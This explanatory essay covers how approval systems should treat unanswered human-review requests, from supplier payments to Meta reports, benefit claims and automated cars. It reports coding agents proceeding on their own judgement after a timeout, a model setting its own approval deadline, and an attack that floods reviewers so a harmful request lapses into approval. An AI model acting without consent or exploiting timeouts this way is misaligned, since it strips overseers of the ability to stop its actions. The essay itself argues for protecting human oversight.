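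The rule also protects only patients who have already appealed once. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, from the US health policy organisation KFF, reports that insurers refused 4.1 million requests for advance approval that year. Patients or their doctors appealed about 470,000 of these refusals (11.5%), and 80.7% of those appeals overturned the original decision. People probably appeal the stronger cases, so the unchallenged refusals may have been sounder, but some were probably wrong. KFF doesn't separate out the appeals that plans forwarded after missing the deadline, so its figures don't show how often the rule takes effect.

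Indirect evidence suggests that plans usually meet their deadlines. CMS publishes Star Ratings, which score each plan's quality, partly on whether it decides appeals on time. In April 2026 CMS finalised changes that remove measures of administrative processes, according to AHA's *CMS finalizes policy and technical changes* (2026). Reed Smith's *CMS makes structural changes to star ratings system for Medicare Advantage* reports that the timeliness measure will be dropped from the 2029 ratings. Plans perform very well on many of the measures CMS proposed to remove, according to a summary by the Pharmacy Quality Alliance. But they earned those scores while CMS was publishing them, and they may become slower once timeliness no longer affects their ratings. If they do, the duty to forward a late case, which remains in place, will matter more.

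Medicare can send an unanswered appeal to an outside contractor because it pays that contractor to decide appeals by a deadline. The company in the example has no independent body for supplier payments, and paying for one would make little sense when a day's delay costs £100. If the finance manager hasn't answered by 10:00 on Monday, the software can't escalate the decision any further.

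## Automatic rejection, and why silence should not count as approval

By 10:00 on Monday, the reviewer, the backup and the finance manager have each had time to respond, and none of them has approved or refused the £48,000 payment. The software should now close the request without paying.

The company required human approval for this payment because it didn't trust the agent to decide alone, and nothing since Friday has made the agent more trustworthy. If silence counted as approval, the company would review payments only on working days, when a colleague might have spotted a strange one anyway, and would let them through unreviewed over a weekend when everyone is away.

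### Mistakes that somebody notices

Computer security has followed similar reasoning for decades. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, 1975) lists fail-safe defaults among its design principles for systems that control who can read or change data. Under this principle, the system refuses access unless somebody has explicitly granted it.

They argue that a designer's mistakes are more likely to be reported when the system refuses access by default. A forgotten rule then locks out someone who should have access, and that person complains. If the system allows access by default, a forgotten rule lets in someone who shouldn't have access and has no reason to report the mistake.

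If a company rejects a genuine payment when no reviewer answers, the supplier will phone about its money. But if it approves a payment to a fraudster, it may not find out until the real supplier sends a reminder weeks later. Approval by silence also hides a shortage of reviewers, because the payments go out on time and nobody complains.

In the tutorial for Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, software for controlling what agents may do, a request that nobody answers within 300 seconds is denied by default because "an unanswered escalation should not silently become an approval". A developer can change the default to allow the action, but Microsoft says this is rare because an unimportant action wouldn't need a reviewer.

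The tutorial's sample policy also combines a safe timeout with an unsafe default elsewhere. Its rule for money transfers is an ordinary refusal with the words "requires human approval" in the message, and the program checks for those words to decide whether to ask a person. If somebody deletes them by accident, the program refuses every transfer. Microsoft warns that nobody would notice until a real transfer failed. No money would have gone missing by then.

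However, the sample policy allows the agent to use any tool that no rule mentions. The agent can write files without asking because nobody listed that tool. If a company added a new payment tool and forgot to write a rule for it, the agent could pay anyone, and the timeout wouldn't help because there would be no approval request.

The toolkit can also require several reviewers to agree. If two must approve and only one has answered by the final deadline, the request should expire like any other that lacks a required approval.

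### When rejection costs less

Rejecting a good action has a cost too, and a simple rule compares the two. Let p be the probability that the action is harmful, H the harm it would do and D the cost of refusing it if it is good. Letting the action go ahead loses pH on average, while rejecting it loses (1 − p)D. Rejection is therefore cheaper when pH is greater than (1 − p)D, which rearranges to

p > D / (D + H)

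Suppose that refusing a genuine supplier payment costs £300, because a new request takes three more days at £100 a day. If the company never recovers money it pays to a fraudster, H is £48,000. The threshold is 300/48,300, or about 0.6%, so the software should reject the payment if more than one such request in 161 is fraudulent. At the rate assumed in the earlier example, one in twenty, paying loses £2,400 on average and rejecting loses £285.

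The company doesn't need an accurate figure for p. Even if its estimate of one in twenty were eight times too high, rejection would still cost about the same as paying. It would need far better evidence to show that p is below the threshold. If it had checked 480 of these requests and found no fraud, it could only just be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.6%. A company that sees ten changes of bank details a month would take four years to collect that many.

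The threshold varies a great deal between actions. These figures are invented.

| Action | Cost of refusing a good action (D) | Harm of a bad action (H) | Reject if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay £48,000 to a changed account | £300 | £48,000 | 0.6% |
| Email an offer to 10,000 customers | £200 | £5,000 | 3.8% |
| Overwrite a draft that has a backup | £40 | £10 | 80% |

For the draft, the software should go ahead unless the change is very likely to be wrong. But then there is little reason to stop the agent at all. The company could let it overwrite drafts and notify the owner, who can restore the backup.

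A broad trigger also weakens the case for rejection, because it sends reviewers many harmless actions and so lowers p. In OpenAI's snapshot of its automated reviewer for coding agents, the reviewer denied 7 of 720 actions, or about 1%. The snapshot is illustrative, and a denial doesn't prove that an action was harmful. But if those seven were the harmful ones, rejecting an unanswered request would save money only where H was more than about 102 times D. The supplier payment passes that test with a ratio of 160, but many coding actions wouldn't. A company with many such requests should narrow the trigger before it considers treating silence as approval.

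The rule doesn't depend on how reliably reviewers answer. The default outcome applies only when nobody has answered, so a better chain of reviewers reduces the losses from a bad default but doesn't make it a good one. In the earlier example, a chain of three people left 5.8% of requests unanswered, so about 58 of every 1,000 payments like this one would expire. Paying all 58 would lose about £138,000 on average, and rejecting them all would lose about £16,000.

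For a protective action, such as removing a harmful post, D can be larger than H, and the same rule then argues against rejection.

### What an unanswered request may contain

The p in the rule is the share of harmful actions among unanswered requests, which may differ from the share among all requests. Reviewers probably answer the easy ones first and put off any that look odd. If a share f of harmful requests and a share g of good ones go unanswered, the chance that an unanswered request is harmful is

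pf / (pf + (1 − p)g)

Suppose 5% of requests are harmful, and 40% of the harmful ones and 20% of the good ones go unanswered. Then 9.5% of the unanswered requests are harmful, nearly twice the overall rate.

A fraudster can increase f on purpose. If the company pays whenever nobody objects, the best time to send new bank details is the Friday evening before a bank holiday, when reviewers are less likely to act. An attacker who controls part of what an agent reads could make the agent flood reviewers with harmless requests, much as in Turan's simulation, so that a harmful one is approved when its timer runs out. Under automatic rejection, these tactics only cause a delay.

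An acknowledgement makes it more likely that a silent reviewer has read the request and is content with it, but doesn't prove either. The backup who acknowledges the supplier request at 19:50 on Friday might say nothing more until Monday because the supplier's office is closed. Software that treated this silence as consent would pay the money while the one person who had noticed the request was waiting to check it.

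### Claude Code's 60-second timer

In July 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, discovered that it had begun to treat their silence as permission to continue. The change affected AskUserQuestion, a tool the agent uses to ask users multiple-choice questions, such as which database a new project should use.

nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (2026) gives the fullest account. It is an opinion piece on a site that favours rival ways of building software, but it relies on a detailed analysis of the program's code by Olaf Alders, a developer. In version 2.1.198, released on 1 July, the tool waited 60 seconds for an answer. It then told the agent that the user might be away and that it should "proceed using your best judgment based on the context so far".

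The question looked like any other for the first 40 seconds, and a countdown appeared only in the last 20. If a user stepped away partway through a set of questions, the tool submitted the unfinished answers and the agent guessed the rest. The release notes didn't mention the timer, and users could turn it off only with an undocumented setting that they shared with each other.

Aleksey Nogin reported the problem on 2 July as issue 73125 on Anthropic's GitHub issue tracker, where it drew 384 thumbs-up and 143 comments. Anthropic released version 2.1.200 on 3 July, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026). In the release note, Anthropic said that the questions would no longer continue by default and that users could opt in to a timeout.

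The headline of the nocode.tech article exaggerates, because the timer did not approve actions. Requests for permission to use a tool or start work on a plan still waited for an answer. But some users had turned off permission requests or approved certain commands in advance. For them, as nocode.tech points out, the agent stopped only when it asked a question. If it asked whether to release new code to a test system or to the live website, could already run the release command, and got no answer in time, it would act on its guess at once.

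Thariq, the Anthropic developer who made the change, explained on Hacker News that many users had told him questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs. He said feedback inside the company had been good, but that the timer should have been optional from the start and mentioned in the release notes, and he apologised. He also wrote that he "did not really intend AskUserQuestion to be a safety gate", though he recognised that some users had come to rely on it as one.

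He was trying to solve a real problem. Another user in the discussion described leaving Claude to work for hours and returning to find that it had asked a question early on and done nothing since. In the rule above, D was several hours of lost work. For most questions H is probably small, since the user can ask the agent to redo a part they don't like.

The tool applied the same sixty-second timer to every question, but a limit that may be fine for choosing a file name may be reckless for choosing which database to change. Users understandably saw questions as a safeguard. According to Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on the agent, permission requests and questions go through the same function, and the agent stays paused until that function returns an answer.

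The timer also ran out on people who were present. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026), a developer's blog post of 9 July, describes the agent answering its own question three times when the writer, who was still working with it, had stopped to think. By then the newest version no longer did this by default, so the writer may have been using an older one.

The timer still exists as an option. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout) for waiting for Claude Code*, lists the choices as 60 seconds, 5 minutes, 10 minutes or never, with never as the default. Each user chooses their own setting, so a shared project can't force the timer on or off for everyone who opens it.

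Accounts differ on what the agent does when this timer runs out. Tsukuboshi says it takes whichever option was already selected on the screen, while Alders, who analysed the July version, says it used its own judgement. The difference matters to anyone who turns the timer on, because the selected option may simply be the first in the list. Anthropic has also blocked one indirect route to the timer. When another program runs Claude Code, the question tool now denies any answer from that program that sets an undocumented timeout field.

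### When the agent sets the timer

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable timer. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026) explains how it works and how to remove it. Mercer is a pen name for staff at Aident, which sells software for connecting agents to other tools. If a question from Codex includes the optional field autoResolutionMs, the program that displays the question may settle it after the number of milliseconds given in that field. Users were seeing a 60-second countdown, after which Codex chose an answer.

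A request for a setting to turn this off was still open on 31 July 2026. A commenter in the discussion with Thariq said that OpenAI had refused to add the setting, and that some users had changed the program's public code instead.

Letting the model set the deadline is a worse fault in this design than making the deadline short. The model fills in the deadline field when it asks the question, so the system under review controls how long the person has to stop it.

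Mercer's first remedy is a standing instruction telling Codex to leave the field out, but some users found that the field still appeared. The second is a hook, a small program that deletes the field before the question reaches the screen. The hook is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the model following an instruction. Mercer recommends testing it by asking Codex to offer a harmless choice and waiting 75 seconds, and warns that an update could break it.

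Approvals in Codex mostly work differently from questions. According to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, when a command or file change needs approval, the program the person is using must return a decision such as accept, decline or cancel. But if the agent wants to use a connected app in a way that has side effects, Codex may ask for approval through the same type of message it uses for questions. A developer who adds a timer for unanswered questions has to make sure it can't answer these approvals too.

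### Permission given in advance

People who want an agent to continue without them can say so before they leave. One user in the Hacker News discussion tells Claude when they are going to make dinner and gives it two hours of data collection to do in the meantime. Mercer proposes written rules of the same kind. If the user is unavailable, the agent may pick the narrowest option for choices that involve only reading, but it must stop and wait for purchases, deletions, messages to other people and changes to permissions.

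A person who gives such an instruction has made a decision and set its limits when they had the chance to think about them. So has a user who knowingly sets Claude Code's timer to five minutes, although that setting applies to every question the agent might ask. The users who objected in July had not made such a decision.

The finance manager could similarly approve in advance any payment under £500 to a supplier whose bank details haven't changed for a year. These payments would then need no request, leaving reviewers more time for the rest. A payment of £48,000 to a supplier whose bank details changed that day would still have to wait for a person to approve it.

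### A limited time to object

Approval by silence has a long history in the design of automation. The ten-level scale that the National Research Council used for air traffic control goes back to a 1978 report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank on remotely operated undersea vehicles. At their sixth level, the computer chooses an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it.

Later versions of the scale, including the Council's, replaced "plenty of time" with a restricted time to veto. This matters because a person with restricted time may have to guess whether to object, rather than looking into the action first.

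A veto also protects only people who know there is a time limit. For the first 40 seconds of Claude Code's timer, users had no sign that their silence would count as an answer, and anyone who looked away for the last 20 seconds found out afterwards. For those users, the timer was closer to the seventh level, at which the computer acts and then tells the person.

A longer period doesn't help either unless reviewers can check the decision during it. If the company gave its staff until 8:00 on Monday to object to the supplier payment, the deadline would pass an hour before they could phone the supplier.

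Experiments in which the operator is present give some support to requiring consent. In a 2002 study, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper had 12 people each control one, two or four simulated drones while searching for targets. The participants worked manually, with automation that needed their consent, or with automation that acted unless they objected. The automation's advice was always right for half of them and right 95% of the time for the other half. Participants performed clearly better with automation that needed their consent than with either alternative, though the effects on workload and trust depended on the number of drones and the quality of the advice.

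With only 12 participants, this is suggestive at best. It is still useful because the operators were at their screens throughout, so their absence can't explain why consent did better.

But consent doesn't guarantee a proper check. Olson and Sarter, who ran the survey in which airline pilots preferred management by consent, tested it in a 2001 study. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents, each containing a conflict. Either the instruction from air traffic control had incompatible goals, or the automation was about to carry it out wrongly. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the automation go ahead, especially when they were short of time. They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected.

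The study didn't include a group whose automation acted unless they objected, so it can't show which arrangement is safer. It does give reason to doubt that pressing "approve" would have been enough to make the supplier payment safe. A pilot who doesn't see a problem on the screen is also unlikely to object to it. The weakness that Olson and Sarter found would therefore affect both arrangements, and approval by silence adds the risk that nobody is looking.

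Oversight by objection can still be reasonable for an action that does little harm and is easy to undo, provided that someone has acknowledged the request and knows the deadline for objecting. For example, an agent might send its weekly report to the finance team in an hour unless the person who acknowledged the draft stops it. If that person is called away and misses a mistake, the team gets a correction the next day.

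A mistake with the supplier payment could cost the company £48,000, so the request expires at 10:00 on Monday and the company doesn't pay. If the supplier is genuine, it won't be paid by noon and won't ship the parts that afternoon.

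## When automatic rejection does harm

Rejecting the supplier payment at 10:00 on Monday worked because doing nothing was safe. The supplier has to wait, but a new request can still get the invoice paid.

Suppose the supplier then phones to say that someone has broken into its email. A clerk asks the system to block all agent payments to the new bank account, but the block also needs a manager's approval. If the managers still haven't responded and the software rejects the request, the same rule that protected the company at 10:00 leaves the fraudster's account open to payments.

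Automatic rejection leaves things as they are. This does harm when a request is for protection from something already happening, as the clerk's is. It also does harm when someone is owed a decision, by law or by the organisation, because closing the request denies them one. And it can't stop a physical process, so a cold store full of vaccines will keep getting warmer if nobody approves the switch to the backup cooler.

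Whether automatic rejection does harm depends largely on whose request the software rejects. If an automated system proposes to stop a woman's housing benefit and nobody approves it, rejecting the proposal keeps her payments going. But if the system has already stopped the payments and she asks for a human review, rejecting her request keeps them stopped.

### A report that nobody read

An Instagram account that shared only AI-generated or manipulated pictures of Indian women posted a nude image resembling an Indian public figure. A similar picture of her in beachwear, probably the source, appeared in the same post. The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) sets out what happened when another user objected:

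1. The user reported the image to Meta as pornography.
2. Nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's software closed it.
3. The user appealed against the decision to leave the image up, and the software closed the appeal too.
4. The user appealed to the Oversight Board, which selected the case.
5. Meta then looked at the image, concluded that leaving it up had been a mistake and removed it for breaking the rules on bullying and harassment.

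Meta later disabled the account. It also added the image to a bank of known images, which its software uses to find and remove copies, but only after the Board asked why it hadn't.

Meta's software closes a report if it doesn't detect a high likelihood of a violation and nobody reviews the report within 48 hours. Meta told the Board that this can happen to reports of any violation except child sexual abuse material. One purpose of a user's report is to catch what the software missed, but if the software fails to recognise a harmful image, the same failure allows the timer to close the report. The threshold rule can therefore do harm here, although it looks sensible to reject only the reports that seem least likely to be right.

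An appeal is much less useful when the same low score decides what happens to both the report and the appeal. Suppose reviewers reach 30% of reports. If appeals had a separate 30% chance of review, 49% of people who filed a report and then appealed would never reach a person. If the same score decides both, the figure is close to 70%.

The Board pointed out that users may not know that what they submit can be closed automatically without anyone ever reviewing it. It said even a 48-hour wait can be harmful with images like these. In a public comment, the American Sunlight Project warned that a fake intimate image of a female politician could get hundreds of thousands of views and ruin her standing during an election.

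The problem is what the software does when the time runs out, so changing the 48-hour limit wouldn't solve it. A shorter timer would close more reports unread, and a longer one would leave the image up while the user waited.

The Board's decision also covered a Facebook post of an AI-generated nude image resembling an American public figure. Meta's specialists had already reviewed an identical image and added it to the bank, so the software removed this copy automatically. The user who posted it appealed, and the software closed that appeal too. The image stayed down, which the Board agreed was right. Nobody reviewed the user's appeal, but a person had already judged the same image, whereas nobody had looked at the Indian one.

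The Board considered whether Meta should exempt intimate images, both fake ones and real ones shared without consent, from automatic closing. It made no recommendation on the practice because it didn't know enough about how Meta used it across other policies. But it said that automatic closing could significantly affect human rights and called for careful risk assessment and mitigation.

### What Meta has changed since

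The four recommendations the Board did make were about the wording of Meta's rules and what should count as a sign that someone had not consented. In its response, Meta (2024) agreed to replace the word "photoshop" with a broader term and promised to consider other changes, but it didn't mention automatic closing.

In October 2025 Meta extended its ban on sharing non-consensual intimate images to cover AI-generated ones. In its June 2026 decision *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, the Oversight Board called this a necessary step but said it fell short of what the Board had asked for. The rule still contained the word "Photoshop" almost two years after the Board's request.

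The 2026 decision concerns an eight-second video, reportedly made with AI, that impersonated a woman who was not a public figure and showed her underwear in a few frames. An Instagram user posted it in September 2025. The next day, Meta's software flagged it as potentially harmful and likely to spread. Two users then reported it, and one of them appealed. Nobody at Meta reviewed the video at any of these points, and it stayed up. The Board says Meta didn't prioritise it for human review, but this doesn't establish that the 48-hour timer closed the reports.

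Prompt review wouldn't necessarily have helped this woman. When the Board raised the case, Meta's specialists examined the video, decided that it broke no rule and restricted it to adults. Meta said it had no indication that the video showed a real person, because she had not reported it herself. The user who appealed, a friend of hers, said she had already closed her account. The Board overruled Meta and required it to remove the video.

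The Board's decisions on individual posts bind Meta unless carrying them out would break the law, as Global Freedom of Expression's *Oversight Board case of Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* explains. Meta has to respond to the Board's recommendations but doesn't have to adopt them, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more*.

Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), updated on 22 September, lists all three new recommendations as "assessing feasibility". One would let people name trusted friends or relatives to report intimate images for them. Meta says it would struggle to verify that these people had permission, and that false claims could lead it to remove images that adults had willingly shared. This response doesn't mention automatic closing either, so it is unclear whether the 48-hour rule still applies.

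Some governments now set deadlines for removing such images. The Oversight Board lists 48 hours from notification in the United States, 48 hours in the UK and 24 hours from a complaint in India. A company can't meet its obligation under these rules by closing a report, and if it leaves the report unread for 48 hours, it has used all the time the American law allows.

### Protection while the review is pending

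A platform can hide a post until somebody has looked at it, rather than removing it for good or leaving it up. The Oversight Board recommended this in 2022 for the most serious posts in Meta's cross-check queue. The finance software could likewise block payments to the suspicious account for 24 hours as soon as the clerk asks. If the clerk is wrong, a genuine supplier waits another day to be paid.

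Whether to hide a reported post depends on the harm that each hour does. Let q be the probability that the report is right, v the harm from an hour of visibility if it is right, and c the harm from an hour of hiding if it is wrong. Hiding the post is better when

qv > (1 − q)c

If only one report in ten is right, v has to be more than nine times c. That is probably true of a nude image of someone who never agreed to it, but very unlikely to be true of a customer's complaint about a restaurant. A restaurant owner who could hide bad reviews by reporting them would soon report them all. Automatic hiding gives some power to anyone who can file a report, so it should cover only narrow categories of serious harm.

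In 2024, the Board considered asking Meta to presume that all sexual deepfakes and intimate images lacked consent. It concluded that this would risk removing far too many acceptable posts and wouldn't be workable with Meta's automated tools. Hiding a post for a few hours does less damage than removing it, but only if a reviewer reaches it within those hours. Otherwise acceptable posts are harmed, as they very probably were in Meta's general cross-check queue.

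Temporary protection therefore needs its own deadline and enough reviewers to meet it. If that deadline also passes, the system can lift the protection in less serious cases, but keep it in the most serious ones and send them to someone outside the team that missed the deadline. The clerk's block could end after 24 hours unless someone renewed it, but the payments it had stopped would still need a person's approval.

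### When a public authority doesn't answer

Governments had to decide what an unanswered request means long before software designers did. Someone who applies for a licence or a document can't force an official to decide, so the law sometimes treats the official's silence as a decision.

The law may treat silence as a refusal so that the person can appeal. Under the EU's regulation on public access to documents, for example, a person can ask an institution to reconsider a refusal to release a document. If the institution doesn't reply in time, that counts as another refusal, and the person can go to court or complain to the European Ombudsman. When a Medicare appeal isn't decided on time, it goes to an independent reviewer on the same principle, but the patient doesn't have to do anything.

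This is better for the applicant than Meta's automatic closing, which sent the user back into a process with the same timer. But most of the burden still falls on the applicant, who has waited for nothing, doesn't have the document, and must now bring a case against an institution that has given no reasons to challenge. Many people would probably give up, since even an explicit refusal from a Medicare Advantage plan rarely leads to an appeal.

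The EU's Services Directive covers permits that businesses need to provide many kinds of service. If an authority doesn't respond to an application within the period it has set, the law usually treats the permit as granted rather than refused. The authority has to tell applicants about this rule when it acknowledges their application. It can extend the period once if the case is complex, and the period starts only when the applicant has submitted all the documents. Countries can make other arrangements if they have an overriding reason of public interest, which may include the interests of third parties.

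The exception exists because approval by silence lets the business open on time but leaves its neighbours and customers to bear the risk that nobody checked the application. The rule puts pressure on the authority to answer, but it won't necessarily produce careful decisions. An official who is short of time could refuse in the last week, or find that a document is missing, which would prevent the time limit from starting.

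The United States has a similar rule for clinical trials of new drugs. A company can normally begin a trial 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency puts the trial on hold. If the FDA misses something, the trial's participants are the people at risk. An ethics committee must also approve the trial, however, and the FDA can stop it later. To sell the drug, a company must wait for the FDA's approval, even if the agency misses its deadline.

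These rules show who is harmed when the authority doesn't respond, but not how badly. They suggest that approval by silence is tolerable when the applicant has submitted everything required, someone with the power to object knows about the deadline, and the authority can withdraw the permission afterwards. A clinical trial meets these conditions better than a drug on sale, because it involves fewer people and doctors monitor them.

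Suppose software refuses a disability claim and the claimant asks for a person to review it. If the request is automatically rejected when no reviewer acts in time, the software's refusal becomes final without anyone having checked it, which defeats the purpose of the review. Automatically approving the claim is also a problem, because who receives public money would then depend on whether enough reviewers were available.

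When automatic rejection would harm the claimant, a hold with a fixed review date is usually better. If nobody has reviewed the request by then, the claimant can go to an independent body without waiting for a refusal. Any benefit the claimant already receives should continue in the meantime if losing it would hurt them more than a few wrong payments would hurt the authority.

Holding a request also saves the claimant from starting again. They may have spent weeks collecting letters from doctors, and a new claim might count only from the day they submit it. An agent, however, can recreate a payment request in seconds, and old bank details are a reason to do so.

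### A car whose driver doesn't respond

Someone can hold a payment request while they check it, but a car on a motorway can't wait in the same way, because at 130 km/h it travels 36 metres every second. Rejecting its request for a driver would leave nobody ready to take over.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) deals with this problem for automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate without further input from the driver. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, these systems were among the first on sale that let a driver safely hand over control of a passenger car. They work only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

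The car checks whether the driver is available before they have to take over. It looks for signs such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls, and it must have detected at least two of these in the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it gives a warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must ask the driver to take over. It must also do so if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

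Roadworks, bad weather or an approaching motorway exit can also trigger a request, which the regulation calls a transition demand. The times below are for a car travelling at 130 km/h, and the last assumes it brakes as soon and as hard as the regulation normally provides for.

| Time since the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, switches off films and other distractions on its screens, and keeps driving |
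| 4 seconds at the latest | Makes the warning stronger and includes vibration or another signal that the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Turns on its hazard lights and starts a minimum risk manoeuvre to bring itself to a stop |
| About 19 seconds | Comes to a standstill |

The regulation calls the step at four seconds escalation, but the stronger warning goes to the same driver because there is nobody with more authority to ask.

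During the manoeuvre, the car is meant to slow down by no more than 4 metres per second every second. At that rate, stopping from 130 km/h takes about nine seconds and 163 metres. The car has already travelled 361 metres while waiting for the driver, so it needs about 524 metres in all. From 60 km/h it would need about 200 metres.

For an event known in advance, such as the car's exit, the regulation requires the car to issue its request early enough to stop before it if the driver doesn't respond. A car travelling at a steady 130 km/h therefore has to issue the request more than half a kilometre before the exit. A system with a safe state has to leave enough time to reach it, just as the deadline for the supplier payment left time for the transfer.

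The ten seconds don't apply in every emergency. If part of the car fails severely, the car may start the manoeuvre at once. If a collision is imminent, it brakes or swerves without waiting for the driver.

Ten seconds won't be enough for every driver. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 people in a driving simulator took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. They tended to take longer if they had been reading. People may react faster when they see danger, and a simulator can't reproduce real risk, so these times don't show how many drivers would miss the limit on a motorway. But the wide range is a good reason not to base the limit on the average driver.

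Under the regulation, a driver who is slow to respond can still take over during the manoeuvre. But taking hold of the wheel in response to the request ends the automation only if the car detects that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Most approval buttons have no such check, so a reviewer can approve a payment without opening the invoice.

If the driver never responds, the car stays stopped with its hazard lights on until it receives manual input. The driver can't reactivate the automation until they restart the engine.

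A car stopped on a motorway is still in some danger, especially in a traffic lane. The regulation requires it to stop where the risk is lowest in the circumstances, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane. A system may operate above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the manoeuvre, which gives the car a better way to stop.

The same condition makes sense for other systems. Before a company lets an agent run its cold store, engineers should test that the backup cooler can start without anyone's approval. Suppose an agent is moving 200,000 customer records to a new database and stops halfway to ask a question. An automatic rejection would leave half the records in each database. A safe state would be the old database, restored from a saved copy. This is possible only if someone made the copy before the move began and checked that it worked.

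### Choosing the outcome in advance

Before the system goes into use, somebody has to ask, for each type of request, what will happen if the system does nothing, who will suffer and whether anyone can repair the damage. These questions should be settled early because no one will be available to answer them at the final deadline. Some requests need both temporary protection and a later decision. When someone reports a fake intimate image, for example, the platform should provide that protection while it holds the report open for a reviewer.

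| Request | Outcome if nobody decides | Condition that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a supplier whose bank details have just changed | Automatic rejection | Doing nothing causes only a limited delay, and someone can easily make a new request |
| Stop a benefit that a person already receives | Automatic rejection of the proposal to stop it | Continuing the payments does less harm than stopping them by mistake |
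| Review an automated refusal of a disability claim | Hold | A named person must look at it by a set date, and the claimant can go to an independent body if they don't |
| Remove a reported intimate image, or block a suspicious account | Temporary protection | Harm would come quickly, the protection is easy to undo, and a reviewer can check it soon |
| Take over a moving car, or keep a cold store cold | Safe state | Engineers have prepared and tested it, and the system has time to reach it without a person |
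| Send a routine weekly report | Approval by silence | A mistake does little harm and is easy to correct, and someone has acknowledged the draft and knows the deadline for objecting |

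## Notification, records and what the system does next

At 10:00 on Monday, the software closes the request for the £48,000 payment and marks it "expired". The supplier expects the money by noon, the agent has an unpaid invoice on its list, and the finance manager may still open Friday's message and press "approve". All three need to be told that the request has closed, though not all in the same message.

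| Who | What they need to know | What they can then do |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent | Nobody decided, the money hasn't moved, and when it may ask again | Leave this invoice alone and carry on with other work |
| The clerk who gave the agent the task | The same, plus how to make a new request | Check the bank details, or find someone who can |
| The supplier | The payment will be late, and the company needs to confirm the bank details | Decide whether to ship the parts anyway |
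| The reviewer, the backup and the finance manager | The request has closed, so the buttons in their old messages no longer work | Explain why they didn't answer, and pass on anything they know |
| Whoever runs the approval process | Three people in a row didn't answer | Find out why |

The clerk could receive this notice:

> **Payment not made because the request expired without a decision**
>
> The request to pay the supplier £48,000 expired at 10:00 today because none of the three people who received it approved or rejected it. The company has not sent any money. The supplier's bank details changed on Friday and nobody has checked the new ones. To ask again, call the supplier on the number we had before Friday, then open a new request and record what they tell you. Please don't pay this invoice any other way.

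The subject line matters most because some people will read nothing else. "Payment rejected" would lead the clerk to ask the finance team what was wrong with the invoice.

The company should phone the supplier on the old number instead of replying to the email that gave the new bank details. It shouldn't mention that no reviewer answered over the weekend, since this would show a fraudster when to try again. But a benefit claimant needs to know that no person has looked at their case, because this may allow them to go to an independent body. Their notice should also give the date from which they can do so and say whether their payments continue in the meantime.

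The notice to reviewers who didn't respond shouldn't read like a reprimand, or they may learn to approve things just before the deadline. It can ask them to choose a reason with one tap: they were away, they didn't see the message, they couldn't check the facts in time, or they thought someone else had it. These problems have different remedies, and adding staff won't help if the messages go to a folder nobody opens.

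Someone outside the approval chain has to receive the expiry alert, because the three people who missed the request may miss the alert too. That person should hear immediately about a £48,000 payment, but a weekly list is probably enough for small payments.

Joshi recommends telling the agent where any refusal came from, such as a person, a rule or the absence of anyone to ask, and that the action did not happen. An agent told only "denied" may try again or look for a way round. For the supplier payment, the message could be: "Expired. No person approved or rejected this payment, and the money is still in the account. Do not request it again without new information, and do not pay this invoice by another route." Joshi notes that such wording can discourage a model from trying again but can't prevent it.

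### Expired, rejected and skipped

An agent that asks a person something can fail to get a yes for several reasons, and it should act differently in each case.

| Status | What happened | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | A person looked at the request and refused it | Somebody objects to the action |
| Skipped | A person saw a question and chose not to answer | The person will let the agent decide, within the permissions it already has |
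| Expired | Nobody answered in time | Nothing about what anyone wants |

"Skipped" makes sense only for questions, such as which layout a web page should have. A reviewer who skips a payment request has not approved it.

In 2026, users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, found that it was mixing up two of these statuses. The agent can show multiple-choice questions, which users can answer or skip. The agent was receiving the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have" when nobody had responded.

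DevinBaillie (2026), in *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, a report on Cursor's user forum, measured how long the tool took to return a skip message. The user had the agent ask four different sets of questions, twice each, and left them unanswered. All eight attempts ended with the same message.

| What the agent asked | Delay in the first run | Delay in the second run |
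|---|---|---|
| Four questions with one choice each | 2h 35m 29s | 1h 39m 09s |
| Two questions with one choice each | 18m 28s | 2h 19m 49s |
| One long question | 20m 30s | 2h 19m 06s |
| Four questions with several choices each | 3h 17m 24s | 2h 03m 24s |

In an earlier overnight session, the message had arrived after about 44 seconds. At least once it arrived while DevinBaillie was typing an answer, which the agent never received. The agent couldn't detect the error, because the same message appears when a user deliberately skips a question. If the question was whether to delete files, the agent could take the user's silence as permission to decide for itself.

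These trials come from one user in one chat, so they can't show how long the delay usually was or how many people it affected. The fault is well established, since other users reported the same message on later versions and Cursor's staff confirmed the cause. While a question waited, the connection between the editor and Cursor's servers could sit idle long enough to drop. The question then ended with an empty result, which the software turned into the message about a skip. The delay varied because it depended on when the connection failed.

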